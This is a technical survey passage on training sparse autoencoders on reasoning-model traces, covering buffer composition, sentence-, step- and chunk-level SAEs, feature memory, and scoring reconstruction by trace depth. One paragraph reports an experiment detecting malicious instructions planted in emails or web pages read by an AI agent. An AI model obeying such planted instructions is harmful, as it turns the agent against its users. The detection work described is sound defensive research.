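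### A test on reasoning traces

The size of a trace buffer is the number of problems times the traces per problem times the tokens recorded per trace. Existing datasets differ widely in the first two. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) uses 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B generated for only 60 AIME problems, 100 for each. If the traces averaged 12,400 tokens, they would yield 74 million activations, more than enough for a 32k dictionary by the web-text figures. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues used 103,000 problems with about one window of text for each.

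A test could hold the buffer at 40 million activations, the width at 32k and the training budget at 1.28 billion, and compare four ways of filling the buffer:

| Problems | Traces per problem | Tokens per trace | Tokens the model must write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,000 | 1 | 1,024 | 484M |
| 390 | 100 | 1,024 | 484M |
| 3,200 | 1 | 12,400 | 40M |
| 32 | 100 | 12,400 | 40M |

The first two buffers contain the same number of traces and differ only in the number of problems, as do the last two. Comparing the first with the third shows the effect of taking fewer tokens from each of many more traces. The 1,024 tokens would have to come from random positions throughout each trace, or the buffers would also differ in trace depth. The mix of subjects and difficulty should be as similar as possible across buffers, although that is hard with only 32 problems.

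The test traces should come from problems that are not in any buffer. A second test set, with new traces for the training problems, would show how closely an SAE has adapted to those problems. A much higher EV on the second set would mean that the buffer has too few problems, even if adding tokens from the same problems no longer raised EV. Training each SAE with several seeds would show whether the differences exceed random variation, and matching features between runs could reveal changes that EV does not reflect.

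Results from language models suggest that the buffers with few problems would do worse. Chai and Xiong found that concentrating repeats on fewer samples raised the loss even when the total and distinct token counts stayed the same, and that repetition was more harmful when the text was more predictable. A hundred traces of the same problem share the problem statement, much of the notation and probably many intermediate results, though they are not exact repeats. If the researcher recorded activations from the problem statement, an SAE trained for 32 passes over the buffer would process them 3,200 times.

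Replay would save the most in the first two designs, because generating the traces takes twelve times as many tokens. Choosing the most varied activations from each trace, instead of random positions, might also reduce the compute needed. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on web text with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. Compared with random selection, it produced features that a language model could describe more accurately in 79% of comparisons, but it gave worse reconstruction. It also favoured large activations. In the smallest sample from Gemma 2 2B, their average norm was 29% above that of the full data. On R1's traces, the method would probably select many of the unusually large activations in the stock opening.

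## Training on sentences, steps and linked tokens

An ordinary SAE reconstructs each token's activation separately, but a reasoning step, such as checking an answer by substitution, can span dozens of tokens. Some researchers therefore give the SAE a larger unit, such as a sentence, a step or a fixed-length chunk. Others keep the token as the unit but let earlier tokens contribute to its reconstruction. Of the methods described here, only the sentence-based one has been used to train SAEs on traces from reasoning models. The others used general text or short worked solutions.

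### Sentence averages

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine reasoning models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They had the models generate traces for questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and split the traces into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. They then averaged the activations within each sentence:

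$$\bar{x}_s = \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{t \in s} x_t$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of tokens in sentence $s$. A TopK SAE reconstructs $\bar{x}_s$ from three active features, chosen from a dictionary of only 5 to 50. The limit of three reflects an assumption that each sentence mainly belongs to one to three categories of reasoning. Each feature then represents something many sentences share, and the SAE acts much like a clustering algorithm.

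The training set has 430,122 sentences from 12,102 prompts, or about 36 per prompt. If an average sentence has 20 tokens, the sentence vectors replace 8.6 million token activations. At a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number, that reduces storage from 70 GB to 3.5 GB per layer, and from 423 GB to 21 GB for the six layers used in each model. The language model still has to process every token, so its compute doesn't fall. At 20 tokens per sentence, the traces would average about 710 tokens, much shorter than the 12,400-token AIME traces.

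This small number of vectors is enough because the dictionary has only 15 features. There are about 28,700 sentences per feature, and Koriagin and colleagues found that EV on web text levelled off at only about 1,200 distinct activations per feature.

Averaging activations over a sentence discards how features vary from token to token. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on the word "Wait" and zero on the other 19 tokens of a sentence. It contributes 0.5 to the average, while a feature with a strength of 1 on every token contributes 1. Averaging therefore favours features that stay active throughout the sentence over those that are active only briefly, at the point where the reasoning changes direction.

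The loss in variance can be large. If two tokens in the same sentence have an average correlation of $\rho$, the sentence averages retain a share of the token variance equal to

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n_s}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ and 20 tokens, this is 24%, so even an SAE that reconstructed every sentence average perfectly would leave 76% of the variance between tokens unexplained. The value of $\rho$ is only an illustration, but the formula shows why EV on sentence averages isn't comparable with EV on tokens.

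### Choosing the categories

Venhoff and colleagues chose the layer and the dictionary size by how well a language model could describe and use the resulting categories. For each reasoning model, they trained SAEs at six layers and ten sizes, from 5 to 50 features in steps of five. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a title and description for each feature from 100 sentences that activated it most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same cluster. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then graded the descriptions in three ways:

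- Consistency is how accurately it could sort sentences into and out of a category using the description.
- Completeness is how well it thought sentences fitted the categories that the SAE had assigned them to.
- Independence is the share of category pairs that it judged to have different functions.

The average of the three scores rose with dictionary size but began to flatten at 10 to 20 features. For individual models it sometimes flattened earlier, and the selected dictionaries have 5 to 15 features. None of the three scores measures reconstruction. The completeness score also can't reveal a type of reasoning that the dictionary lacks, because it only measures how well sentences fit the existing categories.

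The categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, include "Applying Known Formulas" and "Stating Intermediate Results". Across the nine models, the categories tend to be mathematical and often include one for numerical calculation. Venhoff and colleagues later used the categories to steer base models.

To check the labels, a person described the 15 categories of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B from example sentences, without seeing o4-mini's descriptions. Eight matched o4-mini's exactly, six matched partly and one did not match. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject matter and o4-mini the function. For example, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" for the category o4-mini called "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues take this as a sign that o4-mini captured the more useful level of description. But they prompted o4-mini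 to find a cognitive function, so it would probably have named one even for a cluster that mostly reflects subject matter.

The features also looked stable across random seeds. Venhoff and colleagues trained the 15-feature SAE for this model five times and matched the features between every two runs. On average, 93% of the matched features had a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. This test may be easier to pass than it seems. They also report that feature directions within a single SAE typically had cosine similarities near 1, and if that is true of this SAE, even badly matched features could exceed 0.7. A comparison with randomly paired features would show how much of the 93% reflects real agreement.

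### Reconstructing the text of a step

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, reconstruct the words of a step instead of its activations. Their method uses two language models, an encoder and a decoder, which both start from the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B:

1. The encoder reads the problem and all earlier steps, then the current step. Its last hidden state, $h_k$, summarises what it has read.
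2. A single layer turns this into a list of feature strengths, $f_k = \text{ReLU}(W h_k + b)$.
3. The decoder reads the problem and the earlier steps, but receives only $f_k$ in place of the current step, and has to write that step token by token.

For a step with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$ and earlier text $C_k$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(t_i \mid C_k, f_k, t_{<i}) + \lambda\,\|f_k\|_1$$

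The first term rewards the decoder for writing the right step. The second penalizes information in $f_k$, which encourages the encoder to leave out anything the decoder can find in the earlier text. If an earlier step found that Anna has 12 apples and the current one doubles them, $f_k$ has to convey the doubling but not the 12. A feature therefore represents part of what distinguishes this step from others that could have followed. It need not correspond to any direction in the original model's activations, because the encoder is only initialized from that model's weights.

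The training program adjusts $\lambda$ by 1% at a time to keep the sum of the feature strengths near 10. This limits their total strength but not how many features are active. On an average step, about 260 features (29%) are active in the Qwen version and about 320 (16%) in the Llama version, several times as many as most token SAEs use.

Yang and colleagues tested the features by training a small three-layer network to use them to predict a step's properties. For comparison, they trained the same network on features from a token SAE, which a transformer combined across the step. The baseline in the table uses only overall frequencies and averages, and no features.

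| Input to the predictor | Correctness, GSM8K | Correctness, MATH-500 | Step length error, GSM8K | First-token perplexity, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.5% | 70.7% | 28.0 | 61.0 |
| Token SAE, combined | 74.4% | 86.9% | 25.8 | 61.6 |
| Step-level, Qwen | 78.6% | 82.7% | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| Step-level, Llama | 80.6% | 86.2% | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The largest gains are in predicting the step's length and first token, as expected, because $f_k$ has to contain enough information for the decoder to write the step. The gains in judging correctness are smaller, and the token SAE does slightly better on MATH-500. The encoder reads the finished step, so the experiment can't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that language models have some awareness of whether a step is correct before they write it.

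The same kind of predictor does worse with $h_k$ than with $f_k$ on every property. In the Qwen version, its error on step length is 22.7 with $h_k$ and 2.1 with $f_k$. But $h_k$ must contain at least as much information, because $f_k$ is calculated from it. A poor score on such a test can therefore mean that the information is hard for a small network to extract, which may also be true of the token SAE.

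Yang and colleagues also moved features between problems by encoding a step in its original context and having the decoder write it in an unrelated one. Language models rated how independent the result was of the original context, with average scores of 4.91 to 4.99 out of 5. However, the judges had instructions to give incoherent text a high score as long as it didn't repeat the original context. The scores are good evidence that little background leaks into $f_k$, but they don't show that the step keeps its meaning after the move.

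The training data was worked solutions in mathematics and code, split at punctuation or line breaks. The only test on a reasoning model's output used the Qwen version to score answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. With 16 answers per problem, weighting the votes by predicted correctness raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 86.7% to 90%, or from 26 to 27 problems out of 30. Accuracy on AIME 2025 and MATH-500 did not change.

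Training this method on long traces would take a lot of compute. A 12,400-token trace split into 620 steps of 20 tokens averages about 6,200 tokens before each step. If every step were processed separately, the encoder and the decoder would each process about 3.8 million tokens per trace. Reusing the computation for shared context would avoid much of this work.

### Chunks of fixed length

In Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Token Scale*, the unit is a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens. The language model processes two neighbouring chunks from the same document, A and B, without letting either one attend to the other. Averaging the activations in each gives $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$. The researchers compare three training targets, where $\hat{y}$ is the SAE's output:

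$$\text{Mean-Chunk: } \|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_A\|_2^2, \qquad \text{Cross-Chunk: } \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{y}(\mu_A) - \mu_B\|_2^2 + \|\hat{y}(\mu_B) - \mu_A\|_2^2\right)$$

Mean-Chunk works like the sentence averages, but with longer spans and a far larger dictionary. Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring chunk, which favours features for what the two passages share, such as their topic, over features for the wording of either. Joint-Chunk does both, reconstructing chunk A from the whole dictionary and predicting its neighbour B from the first half.

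Wang and colleagues trained these SAEs and two token SAEs on layer 21 activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using a billion tokens of the Pile. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active. They sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strongly activating passages shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain. 34.8% of Mean-Chunk features were high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK.

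Cross-Chunk was best at finding another passage from the same document when the two shared few words. The right passage was among its first five results 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the better token SAE. Mean-Chunk, however, was better at detecting backtracking after cue words were removed, with a recall of 66%, compared with less than 5% for both token SAEs.

Neighbouring chunks of a trace nearly always concern the same problem, so the problem's subject and notation are the easiest way to predict one chunk from the other. A change of approach may occur in only one of the two. Cross-Chunk would therefore probably learn more about a trace's subject than about how the reasoning proceeds, which makes Mean-Chunk the better candidate for studying reasoning.

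Mean-Chunk also reached an EV of 93.8%, but this measures how well it reconstructs chunk averages. As with sentences, averaging has already removed much of the variation between tokens, so the score doesn't show that Mean-Chunk reconstructs the model's activations better than a token SAE would.

Chunks also reduce the number of training examples. A billion tokens yield at most 31 million separate chunks, since each has at least 32 tokens. That is under 500 per feature, less than half of what EV needed on web tokens, although chunk averages may not need as many. On traces, a researcher would also have to change how the language model processes the text. Running the model on each chunk separately removes the problem statement from nearly all of them, as independent windows do. Running it on the whole trace and then averaging over each chunk would avoid this for Mean-Chunk, but it would undermine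 Cross-Chunk, because each chunk's activations would already contain information from the previous chunk.

### A separate decay rate for each feature

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, keep one activation per token but give each feature a memory. An ordinary BatchTopK encoder first calculates a strength $a_j^{(t)}$ for feature $j$ at token $t$. The SAE then mixes this with the feature's previous state, and the decoder reads the state:

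$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}, \qquad \hat{x}^{(t)} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets each decay rate $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999, along with the other weights. This $\lambda_j$ is unrelated to the penalty weight in the earlier formulas. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on one token and zero afterwards. With $\lambda_j = 0.1$, its state is 9, then 0.9, then 0.09. With $\lambda_j = 0.9$, the state is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and after ten more tokens about 0.28. A slow feature therefore hardly responds to a single token and builds up only if it stays active or keeps coming back.

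Luo and colleagues first tested whether such a memory could explain any of the error that ordinary SAEs leave. They corrected a BatchTopK SAE's reconstruction with its feature strengths from one token earlier, which removed 0.89% of the error on Pythia-160M and about 0.40% on Gemma 2 2B. With feature strengths from 16 tokens earlier, the gain on Gemma fell to about 0.02%. Features from unrelated documents gave no improvement, so the effect is real, though very small.

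Most of the learned memories are also short. The median $\lambda_j$ is about 0.13 on Pythia-160M, so 13% of a state remains after one token and under 2% after two. Features decay more slowly in larger models, with a median of 0.34 on Pythia-12B. Among the example features listed for Gemma 2 2B, the slowest has a $\lambda_j$ of 0.918, so its state halves about every eight tokens.

The slowest 1% of features nevertheless track the topic of a text well. Luo and colleagues joined passages on four subjects and measured the cosine similarity of these features' states between tokens, after subtracting the average. Similarity was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects, while the difference was only 0.03 for the same features' strengths before the memory step. But slow features are harder to explain individually. On Gemma, descriptions of them scored 0.79 for predicting where they activate,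 against 0.89 for fast features.

In another experiment, Gemma 2 2B processed records of an AI agent's work, some of which contained a malicious instruction planted in an email or a web page. Slow features still gave some indication of the instruction up to 350 tokens later, when fast features were close to chance. Luo and colleagues suggest that this comes both from the stored state and from the same features activating again. At the decay rates they list, reactivation must account for most of the effect, because a feature with a $\lambda_j$ of 0.918 retains less than a trillionth of its state after 350 tokens. Retaining even 1% would require a $\lambda_j$ of about 0.987.

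### A predictable part and a new part

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that *Priors in Time* introduces, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens can account for and a part that is new:

$$x_t \approx D\,z_{p,t} + D\,z_{n,t}, \qquad z_{n,t} = \sigma\!\left(D^{\top}(x_t - D\,z_{p,t})\right)$$

Both parts use the same dictionary $D$. An attention layer calculates the predictable code $z_{p,t}$ as a weighted mixture of codes for earlier tokens. The SAE then encodes the remainder, with TopK or BatchTopK as $\sigma$, so only the new code $z_{n,t}$ is sparse. The current activation helps determine the weights on the earlier tokens, so the "predictable" code is not strictly predicted in advance.

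The predictable code changes slowly. In short synthetic stories, it stayed similar across the tokens of one event and changed when the next event began, while the new code and ordinary SAEs mostly followed individual words. In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, similarities in the predictable code matched the correct reading, while those in ordinary SAE features matched the misleading one.

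A similar analysis might divide a reasoning trace into stretches that each pursue one approach, without relying on punctuation or words like "Wait". But the predictable code has thousands of non-zero entries per token, so it is more useful for comparing tokens than for interpreting individual features.

### Reconstruction with matched budgets

Luo and colleagues trained all the methods in the next table on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 features, a limit of 20 active features per token and about 500 million tokens. The Temporal SAE, an earlier design, trains a preset fifth of its features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens. Methods with a memory let the decoder use many more numbers than an ordinary SAE, so the table also gives the EV when the decoder uses only the 20 largest.

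| Method | Numbers the decoder reads per token | EV, all | EV, 20 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.7 | 72.9% | 71.7% |
| Temporal SAE | 19.9 | 70.2% | 68.1% |
| Persistent SAE | 559.5 | 72.5% | 68.9% |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | 3,677.5 | 62.3% | 29.4% |

The Persistent SAE matches BatchTopK only when the decoder can read more than 20 numbers, and it never beats BatchTopK on Gemma. On Pythia-160M, it is 0.2 points ahead when the decoder reads everything and 0.8 points behind when it reads only 20 numbers. The case for this method depends on what its slow features represent, because it doesn't improve reconstruction.

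Temporal Feature Analysis does much worse here than in the paper that introduced it. *Priors in Time* reports an EV of 79% on web text for both Temporal Feature Analysis and BatchTopK, also using Gemma 2 2B. Its SAEs were trained on a billion tokens, twice as many as Luo and colleagues used, and at layer 15 instead of layer 12. Luo and colleagues' version of Temporal Feature Analysis has about 1.07 billion parameters in its attention layer, compared with 75.5 million in the entire BatchTopK SAE, so it may have needed more data. Both comparisons come from researchers promoting their own method, and neither shows which result would hold on other text.

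### Linked tokens in long traces

Luo and colleagues trained on sequences of 256 tokens and tried lengths from 32 to 512 on Pythia-160M. The median $\lambda_j$ rose only from 0.122 to 0.151 over that range, which they regard as stable. They measured how long features persist in documents of up to 1,024 tokens. A 12,400-token trace is about 12 times as long, and cutting it into 256-token sequences would reset every feature's memory 48 times.

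Passing the final state of one sequence to the next would get around this, and it takes only one number per feature. The cap on $\lambda_j$ would then limit how far back the memory reaches. At 0.999, about 0.01% of the state from the problem statement would be left after 9,000 tokens. Applying the same memory to sentence averages would extend its reach, since a feature whose state halves every eight sentences would halve about every 160 tokens. Nobody seems to have tried either method on reasoning traces.

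An SAE that links tokens needs consecutive tokens, so a researcher can't save storage by recording only 1,024 random positions from each trace. An average AIME trace then takes up 102 MB per layer instead of 8.4 MB. Batches are also less varied. The 2,048 activations in each of Luo and colleagues' training steps come from only eight sequences, whereas a shuffled buffer of traces can supply a batch with activations from 80 problems or more.

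## Reconstruction quality deep into a trace

Researchers usually report an SAE's reconstruction quality as a single explained variance (EV), averaged over a few million tokens. On long traces, that average can be high even if the SAE reconstructs activations poorly at token 10,000. The training loss doesn't prevent this failure. The token SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained for comparison weight every position in a batch equally, so the deepest tokens affect the loss only in proportion to their share of the data.

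### How an average hides failure at depth

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of problems from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and AIME, and every trace has the average length for its benchmark. The table groups the tokens by their depth in the trace and gives made-up EVs for an SAE that gets worse late in the trace.

| Trace depth | Benchmarks that reach it | Share of tokens | EV (made up) |
|---|---|---|---|
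| Up to 1,024 | All three | 13% | 75% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | All three | 37% | 75% |
| 4,096 to 8,192 | GPQA, AIME | 33% | 70% |
| Beyond 8,192 | AIME | 17% | 50% |

If the activations vary equally in all four bands, the overall EV is 69%, close to the 68.5% in the preprint by Galichin and colleagues, even though this SAE fails to explain half the variance in the last third of every AIME trace.

The 1,024-token sequences that Galichin and colleagues used couldn't reveal this problem. If the sequences came from the start of traces, the SAE in the example would score 75%. If they came from later in the traces, the model would have computed their activations without the long context that normally precedes a deep token.

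In general, the overall EV is a weighted average of the bands:

$$\text{EV} = \sum_b w_b\,\text{EV}_b, \qquad w_b = \frac{n_b V_b}{\sum_c n_c V_c}$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of tokens in band $b$, and $V_b$ is their average squared distance from the overall mean activation. A band with a small $V_b$ gets less weight than its share of the tokens. If $V_b$ beyond 8,192 tokens were half its value in the other bands, the same four EVs would average 71% instead of 69%.

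### Scoring each band

To measure how an SAE performs at depth, a researcher has to score complete traces and report results separately for each band of trace depths. The researcher sets aside some problems before training, has the model write traces for them, and then runs the model on each trace in a single prefill pass, recording the depth of every activation. Because fewer traces reach the deeper bands, it works well to double the upper limit from one band to the next, from 1,024 tokens to 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. For an SAE with a 1,024-token training window, the first band covers the lengths used in training. The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues has to process every trace from the start to build up its state.

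The test needs no more tokens than the usual one. The 2,048 sequences that Galichin and colleagues scored add up to 2.1 million tokens, or about 170 traces of average AIME length. Tokens from the same trace resemble each other, so the scores are less certain than they would be with 2.1 million independent tokens. A researcher can estimate this uncertainty by recalculating the scores on many random draws of whole problems rather than tokens.

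The usual formulas for normalised error and EV apply to each band, but every band should use the same mean activation $\bar{x}$. If each band had its own mean, a direction that is constantly present in deep activations and absent from early ones would not contribute to the variance, and the SAE would get no credit for reconstructing it.

L0 is best reported alongside reconstruction error, because deterioration deep in a trace can appear in either. A TopK SAE always activates the same number of features, so any deterioration appears in the error. An SAE with a fixed threshold can activate more features on tokens late in the trace, which keeps the error down but makes the representation less sparse.

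To measure added loss, a researcher must choose which activations to replace with reconstructions. If all of them are replaced, the loss at token 9,000 reflects the error at that token and, through attention in the later layers, the errors at the 8,999 tokens before it. Replacing only the activations in one band of token positions excludes errors from before the band. The difference between the two results shows how much of the added loss comes from those earlier errors.

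First tokens need separate treatment. Gao and colleagues found that, at layers where the first token's activation is very large, their SAEs reconstructed it unusually well by normalised error. However, inserting the reconstruction increased the loss more at that position than elsewhere. A small relative error on such a large activation is still large in absolute terms, and the same may apply to R1's attention sinks.

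Added loss is also noisy. Lieberum and colleagues plotted it for each position in 2,048 sequences and could say little more than that it seemed slightly lower for the first few tokens. Pooling the positions in a band helps. So does comparing the model's whole next-token distribution with and without the reconstructions, instead of only the probability of the token that came next. If $p$ is the normal distribution and $q$ the one with reconstructions in place, the standard comparison is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

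$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

When the model sampled the trace itself at temperature 1, meaning directly from $p$, the expected added loss at each token equals this KL divergence, so the divergence measures the same quantity with less noise. On traces the model didn't sample itself, the two can differ, and the added loss can even be negative.

The same added loss is usually a larger relative increase later in a trace, because models tend to predict later tokens better. Adding 0.1 to the model's normal loss raises it by 5% if it is 2.0 and by 20% if it is 0.5.

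### Problem difficulty, vocabulary and norms

EV may fall from one band to the next because the mix of problems changes, rather than because of depth. Only long traces reach the deep bands, and they mostly come from harder problems. For example, an SAE might have an EV of 76% on easy problems and 66% on hard ones, at every depth. If half the tokens in the first band come from easy problems and the deepest band contains only hard ones, EV falls from about 71% in the first band to 66% in the deepest.

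Restricting the comparison to traces longer than 8,192 tokens solves this, because every band then comes from the same traces. In the example, the curve would be flat at 66%. But the result then applies only to long traces, which may be unusual in other ways, such as containing more repetition. Sampling many traces for each problem and comparing short and long traces of the same problem separates difficulty from length.

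The wording of a trace also changes as the model moves from setting up the problem to checking its work and stating an answer, which could make an SAE look better or worse at depth. Suppose the normalised error is 20% on digits and 35% on words, wherever they occur, and both kinds of token have equal variance. If digits make up 30% of the first band and 60% of the last, the average error falls from 30.5% to 26%. A real deterioration of four points would nearly cancel this fall, leaving the average almost unchanged.

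Fixing the mix of tokens removes the effect. If $e_b(v)$ is the normalised error on token type $v$ in band $b$, the researcher can calculate

$$\sum_v r(v)\,e_b(v)$$

with the same reference frequencies $r(v)$ for every band. That works for common tokens, such as digits, equals signs and "Wait", but a rare word may never occur in some bands. It also misses changes in how the model uses a word. An early "so" may introduce a definition and a late one the final answer. Lining traces up by distance from the end helps with this: the last 500 tokens of a 4,000-token trace and of a 12,000-token trace probably do similar work at very different depths.

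Finally, the size of the activations can change with depth. As in comparisons between web text and traces, this affects both the squared error and the variance, so researchers should report the two separately for each band. Cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction is also useful because it does not depend on size.

Activation norms can also affect the SAE itself, because smaller activations push fewer features over a fixed threshold. To test for this, a researcher can rescale each deep activation to the average norm in the first band, run the SAE, and undo the scaling on the output. If the relative error returns to its first-band level, the change in norm caused the increase.

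### The same passage with a shorter prefix

A more direct control keeps the text the same and changes only how much comes before it. For example, the model can process tokens 9,000 to 9,255 of a trace once with everything that precedes them and once with only the preceding 1,024 tokens. The problem, the wording and the stage of the reasoning are identical in both runs, so a difference in reconstruction error must come from the longer context.

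Suppose the squared error is 18 in the first band of these traces, 20 on the passage with the short prefix and 24 with the full one. If the variance is the same in all three, roughly 2 of the total rise of 6 comes from the passage's text and 4 from its context. Repeating the test with prefixes of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens would show how error changes with context length for the same text.

In Llama models, moving a passage closer to the start has no effect by itself, because their attention uses rotary position encoding, which depends only on the distance between two tokens. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the residual stream, so the researcher would have to preserve the original position numbers.

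The shorter run is an imperfect baseline because it starts mid-argument, without the problem statement. The model may represent the passage differently because the text no longer makes sense. A third run, with the problem statement followed by the last 1,024 tokens, would show how much the missing statement matters. The comparison should also exclude the extra first token, for the same reasons as when cutting traces into windows.

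If the researcher cut the SAE's training traces into independent windows, most of the training activations resembled those in the shorter run. The SAE may then reconstruct the passage better with less context, and the gap between the two runs would directly measure how much training on windows worsens reconstruction at full context.

### Error by position in earlier experiments

Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct in contexts of only 64 tokens. They suggest that later activations contain more features, which is plausible because the model has more preceding text to represent. An SAE with a fixed number of active features would then leave more of those activations unexplained.

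Lieberum and colleagues tracked reconstruction error over 1,024 tokens, using SAEs with 131,000 features at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error rose from almost zero over the first few tokens, and how it changed after that depended on which part of the model the SAE reconstructed. Error on attention outputs kept rising but was practically flat after 100 tokens. Error on the outputs of the MLP, the sublayer that processes each token separately, peaked around the tenth token and then declined slightly. Error on the residual stream also kept rising, and took longer to level off. Lieberum and colleagues think attention does more when there is more text to draw on, while MLP layers mostly do local work, such as recognising short phrases.

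The most serious failure was in GPT-2 small, where SAEs trained on 128-token sequences of web text performed normally up to about that length, but their error, L0 and added loss rose steeply later in contexts of up to 1,024 tokens. The failure was worst in the first few layers after the embeddings. The last layer's SAE stayed reliable up to around 200 tokens, while the embedding SAE was reliable only up to its training length. Average activation norms fell very slightly with position, too little to explain the failure.

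Reconstructions from these SAEs also did much more damage on longer test text. Inserting them at early layers barely reduced GPT-2's accuracy on a test with short passages, but reduced it from 41.9% to almost zero on a test with 20 sentences of context per question.

He et al. tested SAEs for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B on longer texts, up to 8,192 tokens, using 166 documents from the long-text benchmark L-Eval. They had trained the SAEs on only the first 1,024 tokens of each document. In the last 1,024 tokens of the test range, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. The deterioration was levelling off by then.

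The rise in L0 offsets a small part of the loss in reconstruction quality. By the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to SAEs for GPT-4, going from 50 to 55 active features reduces the error of a 32k dictionary by just over 1%. If the same relationship applies to Llama, the 12% might have been about 13% with L0 held at 50. The comparison with the training data is a larger source of uncertainty, because the two sets of text differ in kind as well as in position. Comparing the end of each L-Eval document with its own beginning would have avoided this problem.

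In contrast, *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) reports nearly constant quality at six positions between 10 and 1,000. Its SAE estimates text complexity with a separate linear predictor and activates more features for more complex text. On Gemma 2 9B, EV was 78.7% at position 10, 83.3% at position 800 and 81.5% at position 1,000. The number of active features rose from 267 to 290.

| SAEs | Training context | Longest test | Effect of later positions |
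|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 64 | 64 | Higher error |
| GPT-2 small | 128 | 1,024 | Steep rise in error and L0 past the training length |
| Lieberum and colleagues | – | 1,024 | Fast early rise, then mostly flat |
| Yao and colleagues | Last token of each context only | 1,000 | Nearly constant EV, slightly more features |
| He and colleagues | 1,024 | 8,192 | 12% more error, 10% more features |

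### Why the results differ

Within the training length, most of these results fit the same curve. Error rises quickly as the context builds up, then flattens. The 64-token contexts of Gao and colleagues end before the flat part, while Lieberum and colleagues' sequences cover both the rise and the flat part. Yao and colleagues start at position 10, after the steepest part of the rise, and their SAE can activate more features for text that requires them.

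Training on last tokens probably matters too. Each training example came from the end of a long context, so position 10 is the least like the training data of the six positions. It also has the lowest EV, whereas in the other experiments early tokens were the easiest to reconstruct. This is some evidence that SAEs do best at the positions they were trained on, even late in the text.

Whether reconstruction quality is "nearly constant" also depends partly on the measure. The unexplained share was 21.4% at position 10 and 16.7% at position 800, so it was 28% larger at position 10. He and colleagues describe a smaller relative difference, 12%, as a slight decrease in performance, although their figure is for unnormalised squared error.

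GPT-2 and Llama SAEs were both tested on texts eight times as long as those in training, but only the GPT-2 SAEs failed badly. Position encoding is a likely reason. At position 500, a GPT-2 activation includes a position vector that never occurred in the 128-token training sequences, and the SAE for the embeddings has to reconstruct that vector directly. Llama adds no such vector, so its later positions differ mainly in how much earlier text the model can draw on.

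This explanation works less well for GPT-2's later layers, where activations are about ten times as large as the embeddings and the position vector is a small part of them. But the model may compute other position signals from that vector. In SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active features both tracked position, with one more active later in the context and the other more active earlier. In a text much longer than any in training, features like these could take values outside the range the SAE was trained on.

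The length of the training context could be another reason. The error on Gemma has already levelled off by 1,024 tokens, so longer text may add little new. A 128-token context ends close to where the error climbs. Training SAEs for the same Llama layer on 128-token and 1,024-token contexts, then scoring both at 8,192 tokens, would separate the effect of context length from that of position encoding.

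### What this implies for reasoning models

For reasoning models, no published curve appears to track explained variance or reconstruction error beyond 4,000 tokens. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) scores an SAE trained on OpenThoughts-114k traces by the share of variance it leaves unexplained, but the SAE's context of 2,048 tokens is only a sixth the length of an average AIME trace.

The Llama result is the closest substitute, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same architecture and handles position the same way. If the 12% carried over, the unexplained share for Galichin and colleagues' SAE would grow from 31.5% to about 35%, lowering EV from 68.5% to about 65%. A modest decline like this seems more likely than a collapse like GPT-2's.

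There are several reasons not to rely on that estimate. The L-Eval test stops at 8,192 tokens, and a third of an average AIME trace lies beyond that. Its documents were also finished texts, while a trace contains abandoned attempts, corrections and results that the model needs thousands of tokens later. The error could have doubled on a few kinds of token and still averaged 12% overall. He and colleagues believe a little fine-tuning on longer sequences would improve their SAEs, but had not yet tried it.

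### Replacing activations during generation

All these experiments used fixed text. When a researcher inserts reconstructions while the model processes an existing trace, the next token always comes from the trace, even if the reconstructions change the model's predictions. During generation, the model samples each token from its altered predictions, and that token becomes part of the context for all later tokens.

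With one SAE at layer 19, reconstruction errors can't build up at that layer on fixed text. The activation there depends only on the tokens so far and the layers up to that point, and the inserted reconstructions affect only later layers, so the SAE receives the same inputs as it would without them. With SAEs at several layers, errors can build up. In GPT-2 small, replacing an early layer's activations usually increased the error and L0 of SAEs at later layers.

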